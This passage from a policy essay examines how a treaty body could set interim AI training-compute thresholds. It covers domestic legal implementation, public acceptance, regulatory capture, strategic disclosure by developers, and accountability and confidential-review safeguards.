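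Agencies can avoid the delay by skipping these steps for good cause, and Bodansky notes that the law on administrative procedure has an exemption for foreign affairs. Licensing would probably work better. If a developer needs a federal licence for any run above 10^22 FLOP, Congress can make it a condition of every licence that the run stays below the treaty limit in force at the time. When the limit changes, officials can enforce it through the licence without writing a new rule. A company could still argue in court that Congress had handed lawmaking to a foreign body, but a floor written into the statute would weaken that argument.

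Under the Dutch constitution, courts can directly apply decisions of international organisations that are sufficiently precise and have been published. British courts can apply such decisions only if an Act of Parliament gives them effect. Without such an Act, the same order could bind a developer in Rotterdam within days but not one in London. A treaty should therefore require each party to have the necessary law in place before it joins.

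### What the public accepts

Legitimacy is also a factual question of whether people believe an institution has the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane think international bodies will thrive in a democratic age only if the public sees them as legitimate. The evidence on this comes mostly from general survey questions about experts and from experiments on courts, climate agreements and international organisations.

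People are divided about government by experts. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked nearly 42,000 people in 38 countries about a system in which experts, rather than elected officials, make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. A median of 49% called it a good way to govern and 46% a bad one. In a Pew survey of 24 countries published in 2024, the median share in favour was 58%. The question was about a whole system of government, so the results probably understate support for a limited power over one technical rule.

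Experiments test the question more directly, because researchers can change one feature of a decision while keeping the rest the same. In 2022 Mikael Rask Madsen and three colleagues published experiments from Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Participants read about court cases, including one about a foreigner facing extradition and one about a fine for burning Qurans. The researchers varied who won and whether a European court had overruled a national one. Who won had a good deal of influence on participants' willingness to accept the judgment, but whether a European court had overruled the national one made little or no difference. Even nationalists did not mind the European court's involvement if they agreed with the result.

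In a 2019 experiment in four countries in different parts of the world, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg described international organisations as more or less democratic, expert, fair and successful. Both how an organisation made decisions and what it achieved affected how legitimate people considered it. Fewer of these qualities made a difference for climate bodies than for economic ones, so the findings may not fully apply to AI.

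Public support also depends on an agreement's terms. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked about 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Support was higher when an agreement cost less, shared the costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. Responses were similar in all four countries.

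None of these studies tested a compute threshold or a rule that binds before governments decide. But they suggest that voters would care more about what an interim order did than who signed it. An order that stopped a foreign company's risky project might be popular almost anywhere. The same order would be harder to defend in a country whose leading developer it halted, especially if a foreign rival seemed to be continuing.

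## Capture and accountability

An interim threshold can stop one company's training run while a rival's continues, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to influence whoever sets it. A common objection to giving experts such powers is that the industry would end up controlling the experts, which political scientists call regulatory capture.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. Under their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured only if it consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single decision that pleases companies does not meet this definition, nor does a bad decision that the regulator reached without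 industry influence.

Engstrom (2013) points out that nobody can apply such a definition without first saying what the public interest is. An accuser also has to show what the regulator would have done without the industry's influence. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from laws the legislature has passed. A treaty's mandate could serve the same purpose. Suppose the treaty requires the threshold to cover the 20 most advanced models, and the technical body keeps raising it after meetings with developers until it covers only five. Critics can then measure how far the body has departed from its mandate. A mandate only to keep the threshold "up to date" would give them no such standard, and they could call almost any threshold capture.

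Much of the usual evidence for capture is weak. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to repeal the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have often cited his letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss note that it proves only that one interested observer expected them to.

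In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter emphasise that capture also varies in degree. A technical body that slightly favours developers may still set better thresholds than a conference that never changes them. One powerful state may also steer an international body, a danger that this definition leaves out. Companies and states can both exert influence through information, staff careers, appointments and money.

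### Information that only developers hold

Erben and colleagues admit that they based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published detailed information about its training. A treaty's technical body would start with similarly limited information, and probably with a small staff. When the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

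A company could lie about its training compute. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between its hardware-based and parameter-based estimates as evidence of non-compliance, but they concede that the company could falsify both figures so that they match. Records from cloud providers would be a better check, except that some providers belong to the same company as the developer, and a developer could split a run among several providers. Employees who can safely report violations may be the best protection against carefully falsified figures.

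Strategic disclosure is harder to deal with because a company can influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose, even if everything it says is true. Suppose the treaty sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, which is 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^25. A developer has secretly finished a run of 5 × 10^26 and is about to release a smaller model that took 4 × 10^25. If it announces the large run first, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^25 and the smaller model avoids the extra duties. Another developer in the same position might keep its large run secret so that smaller rivals stay above the threshold and bear the cost of compliance.

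Giving the decision to experts does not remove the problem. Erben and colleagues warn that under ongoing assessment by an expert body, companies could gain a competitive advantage by disclosing capabilities they never deploy. Under a ban like the one in MIRI's draft, this could happen as follows:

1. The limit is 10^24 FLOP. Company A finishes a run of 8 × 10^23 in March, and company B plans a run of 6 × 10^23 for May.
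2. In April, A discovers that a new technique gives models trained with only 4 × 10^23 FLOP alarming abilities. It tells nobody.
3. In May, B rents its chips and starts training. A now reports its discovery.
4. The experts repeat A's test, get the same result and lower the limit to 3 × 10^23.
5. B has to stop, while A keeps its finished model.

The experts did nothing wrong, and their order was right on the evidence they had. But A chose when to report, and it gained a lead over B. A could also have delayed its report to finish its own training run before the experts lowered the limit.

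The treaty could require companies to report certain test results within, say, seven days, so that they couldn't choose when to disclose them and failing to report would be a violation. But a company might then run fewer tests to have less to report, so the technical body would need to do some testing itself. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models itself before their release.

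### Staff and careers

A secretariat would have to recruit many of its experts from AI companies and would lose many of them to the same companies, which pay far more. An official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer. Carpenter and Moss cite a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in several decisions that favoured the industry and left just over a year later for a senior post at a regulated company. They call capture in such cases plausible but far from proven.

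Larger studies disagree about the effect of these career moves. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, by Ed deHaan and three colleagues, mostly found the opposite. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had tended to enforce the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. Neither method would work well for a compute threshold, because patent examiners make thousands of decisions, while a Director-General might issue only three emergency orders in a term, too few to reveal a pattern.

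Companies can also influence experts who never work for them. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen described companies setting the policy agenda, 13 direct advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine the management of information. The interviewees worried mainly about weak regulation or none. The sample is small, and the interviews record what experts believe rather than how influence changed particular decisions. The answers about academics are still relevant to a scientific committee, whose members may need a company's money, chips or models for their own research.

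The case of the International Seabed Authority's secretariat shows how hard such charges are to settle. In August 2022 the New York Times reported that the secretariat had given a mining company, now called The Metals Company, data about valuable areas of seabed that were meant for developing countries. The Authority and the company denied any wrongdoing. The following March, the German government accused Secretary-General Michael Lodge of abandoning the secretariat's neutrality in the debate over when mining could start, and Lodge rejected the accusation. In 2024 the member states replaced him with Leticia Carvalho, by 79 votes to 34. The vote shows that states can remove an official, but not whether the allegations were true.

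### Appointments and money from powerful states

In 2002 the United States used diplomatic and financial pressure to remove José Bustani, the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whom the member states had reappointed unanimously two years earlier. The United States, which paid 22% of the organisation's budget, accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its contribution. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent inspectors there before the war. A special conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In July 2003 an international administrative tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back.

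A Director-General who could lower a compute limit would face the same kind of pressure, with more money at stake. Limiting the Director-General to a single long term would help, because they wouldn't need to please anyone to be reappointed. States could also pay several years of contributions in advance, which would protect the body from sudden funding cuts but make it harder to discipline if it wasted money.

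### Pressure on the EU's threshold

The best-documented attempt to move a compute threshold is Microsoft's request to raise the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in Germany's public register of lobbyists, asked for the change "ideally" before the duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

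Microsoft argued that the existing threshold covered models less capable than the law had intended. It also asked the EU not to count the compute that developers use to generate synthetic data, which would have lowered some models' compute totals without changing the threshold. Its timetable was hardly realistic, because only 40 days remained until 2 August, less than half of the usual objection period.

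Governments were also pressing for a change. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes a French government document of 20 January 2025 that asked for the threshold to be updated by the same date in August. The French economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral AI. In July, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

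If the Commission had adopted 10^26 in 2025, the lobbying would not have shown that it did so for the companies' benefit, although these facts alone could make a convincing case for capture. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, also favoured a revision, together with a mechanism for rebutting a model's classification. Erben and colleagues recommended the same number as Microsoft and would also leave synthetic data out of the count. Their talks with company employees may have influenced them, but they also gave a reason that anyone can check, that 10^25 covers more models than a regulator can examine closely.

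The Commission had apparently not changed the threshold by December 2026, so the lobbying seems to have failed. A critic could also call that capture, since large companies that already comply may welcome a low threshold that burdens newcomers. The economist W. Kip Viscusi made a similar argument about American limits on cotton dust, after large firms that had met them stopped asking for changes. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule can also survive because of inertia, a political system that makes change difficult, or public support. If a higher threshold and an unchanged one both count as capture, critics need better evidence for the accusation than the threshold.

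### Experts or a council of states

A company that wants to influence a technical body has few people to persuade. In MIRI's draft, the Director-General alone can issue the thirty-day order, while confirming it in a council of 15 that decides by majority takes the votes of up to eight governments. Experts also depend more than ministers do on developers for information, work with less publicity, and share a profession with the developers' engineers. In a council, governments that favour a company's competitors may offset its influence over its own government.

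There is also a good case that a council is easier to capture. Conflict-of-interest rules can forbid an expert from favouring a company, but a government delegate who defends a national champion is often following instructions. States can also trade votes across unrelated subjects. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that a country's aid from the United States rose by 59% when it held a rotating seat on the UN Security Council. A compute council with rotating members would invite similar bargains. If the council decides by consensus, a company can block a change by persuading just one government.

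Which body is easier to capture depends on who is trying to influence the threshold. Developers can probably influence experts more easily than a council, by supplying information and offering jobs, unless their own government has a veto. Powerful states probably find a council easier to influence because they have votes there and bargaining is normal. Requiring both bodies to agree would make capture harder but would lose the speed that an interim power is meant to provide. MIRI's draft calls for the second body's agreement only after the first has acted.

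### Who can hold a technical body to account

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability always operates after the fact, whereas checks and balances require several institutions to agree before anyone can act. Letting the technical body set interim thresholds deliberately removes that prior check, so more depends on holding its experts accountable afterwards. The prospect of sanctions can still restrain them before they act.

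People who call an international body unaccountable often disagree about whom it should answer to. Grant and Keohane distinguish a delegation model, in which officials answer to those who gave them power, from a participation model, in which they answer to those their decisions affect. The Director-General in MIRI's draft would answer mainly to the United States and China. A developer in India that had to cancel a project could fairly complain that nobody answered to it, and so could people who feared a limit was too high.

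The delegation model has two versions, which differ on what counts as abuse. In one, experts are agents who must carry out the states' wishes, so any threshold the states dislike is a failure. In the other, they are trustees who may use their own judgement within their mandate, as judges do. A technical body with the power to set interim thresholds has to be a trustee, because if it only guessed what the council wanted, the council could just as well decide itself.

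Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability. Some of them would work much better than others on a technical body.

| Mechanism | Who applies it | What it could do to a technical body |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the organisation | Discipline inspectors and analysts, but not the Director-General |
| Supervisory | Member states | Question, overrule or dismiss the Director-General |
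| Fiscal | Those who pay | Cut the budget, which gives the largest contributors most influence |
| Legal | Courts and tribunals | Annul an order that exceeds the mandate |
| Market | Investors and customers | Very little, since the body sells nothing |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Repeat its tests and criticise its methods |
| Public reputational | The wider public and other organisations | Damage its credibility, if they know enough to judge it |

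Grant and Keohane argue that multilateral organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states. That seems right here too. A Director-General could lose the job over a bad order, but no foreign organisation can dismiss a president who lets a dangerous training run continue. The comparison is less comforting for a country without a vote in the council, which cannot use the first two mechanisms or most of the third.

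### What the safeguards prevent and cost

Publishing its reasons makes it harder for a technical body to secretly favour anyone. The reasons should state who supplied the evidence and when they first had it, so that in the earlier example everyone would learn that A had waited a month. Publishing the data as well would let other scientists repeat the analysis. Publication would cause some delay and risk revealing trade secrets or dangerous methods. It would also show companies which kinds of evidence lead the body to change the threshold.

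Conflict-of-interest rules can bar officials from owning shares in AI companies and make them wait before joining one. These rules prevent an official from profiting directly from a decision. They also shrink the pool of candidates, since many of the people who understand large training runs hold shares in a company that has carried one out. The body could pay departing staff during the waiting period. Paying 20 people $300,000 each would cost $6 million, about the cost of renting 100,000 chips for 30 hours at $2 per chip per hour.

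Capping how much the experts can change the compute limit reduces what anyone can gain by manipulating them. If they may at most halve the limit of 10^24 FLOP, B could still train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, though not the one it had planned. But in that example, a model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP already has alarming abilities, so the cap would leave dangerous runs legal.

An expiry date ends a threshold that resulted from bad evidence or improper influence, even if nobody can gather the votes to cancel it. This does little for B if A needs only a month's lead. Sound thresholds also expire, so companies that dislike one can end it by keeping the council deadlocked.

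A limit of one renewal would stop a Director-General from repeating a temporary order indefinitely, but a danger may outlast both the order and its renewal, particularly if the council can't agree. The treaty could allow further renewals only when there is new evidence and a separate scientific committee approves, so that they don't depend on one person's judgement alone.

Independent review can reveal orders that lack evidence or exceed the technical body's mandate. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, created in 1993, hears complaints from people who believe a Bank project harmed them because the Bank broke its own rules. Its three members cannot have worked for the Bank in the two years before their appointment and can never work for it afterwards. A similar panel could hear complaints from developers and from states without a council seat, which would bring in some of the participation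 model. It would need its own experts, and lobbyists could target it too. The treaty would also have to say whether an order stays in force during the review. A review may come too late to help the developer if the order stays in force, but suspending the order would give every developer a reason to ask for one.

States can correct the experts by overriding a threshold or by recalling the person responsible. An override stops a bad order quickly, but it also lets governments protect their own companies, and the easier it is, the weaker the interim power becomes. Recall deals with an official who keeps abusing the power, but Bustani's case shows the risk that even the threat of dismissal will discourage an honest official from issuing an unwelcome order. It would make sense to have separate procedures, with a fairly easy vote to cancel a threshold and a much harder process to dismiss a Director-General.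 Dismissal would require listed grounds, such as corruption, and a tribunal could stop an unlawful dismissal before it took effect.

### Secret training runs and public reasons

Most of these safeguards work only if someone outside the body can judge its evidence, and much of that evidence would be secret. Microsoft's paper describes a company's training compute as potentially "highly sensitive". Erben and colleagues expect developers to be more protective of their model designs and data sets than of their hardware figures. Even the threshold can reveal a secret: if it were set at a tenth of the largest run that developers had reported in confidence, every rival could infer from a new threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP that someone had finished a run of 5 × 10^26.

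A developer that had to stop a training run for secret reasons could bring a case like that of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN Security Council keeps a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, often based on secret intelligence, and states must freeze the assets of the people on it. The EU froze Kadi's assets in 2001. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the measure as it applied to him, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The EU put him back on its own list with a short summary of reasons, but he won again in 2013 because the authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations.

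In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who hears appeals from people on the list. The Ombudsperson questions the person concerned, can read confidential material if the state that holds it agrees, and reports to the committee that manages the list. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the name, or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Kadi came off the UN list in October 2012 after such a review.

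A compute treaty could give a few independent reviewers the whole file behind an interim threshold, including the test results and the developers' reports. They would check that the evidence existed, that it supported the threshold and that no company had delayed disclosing it. Within two weeks they would publish their conclusion and how each reviewer had voted. If most of them found the evidence inadequate, the threshold would end unless the council voted to keep it. The technical body could publish a fuller account a year or two later, when most of the commercial secrets would have lost their value.

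The Ombudsperson depends on states that may refuse to share their intelligence, so a treaty should require the technical body to give its reviewer everything it used. Confidential review could replace much of what a court needs, but it could not replace criticism by the many scientists excluded from it, one of whom might have noticed that the test was flawed.
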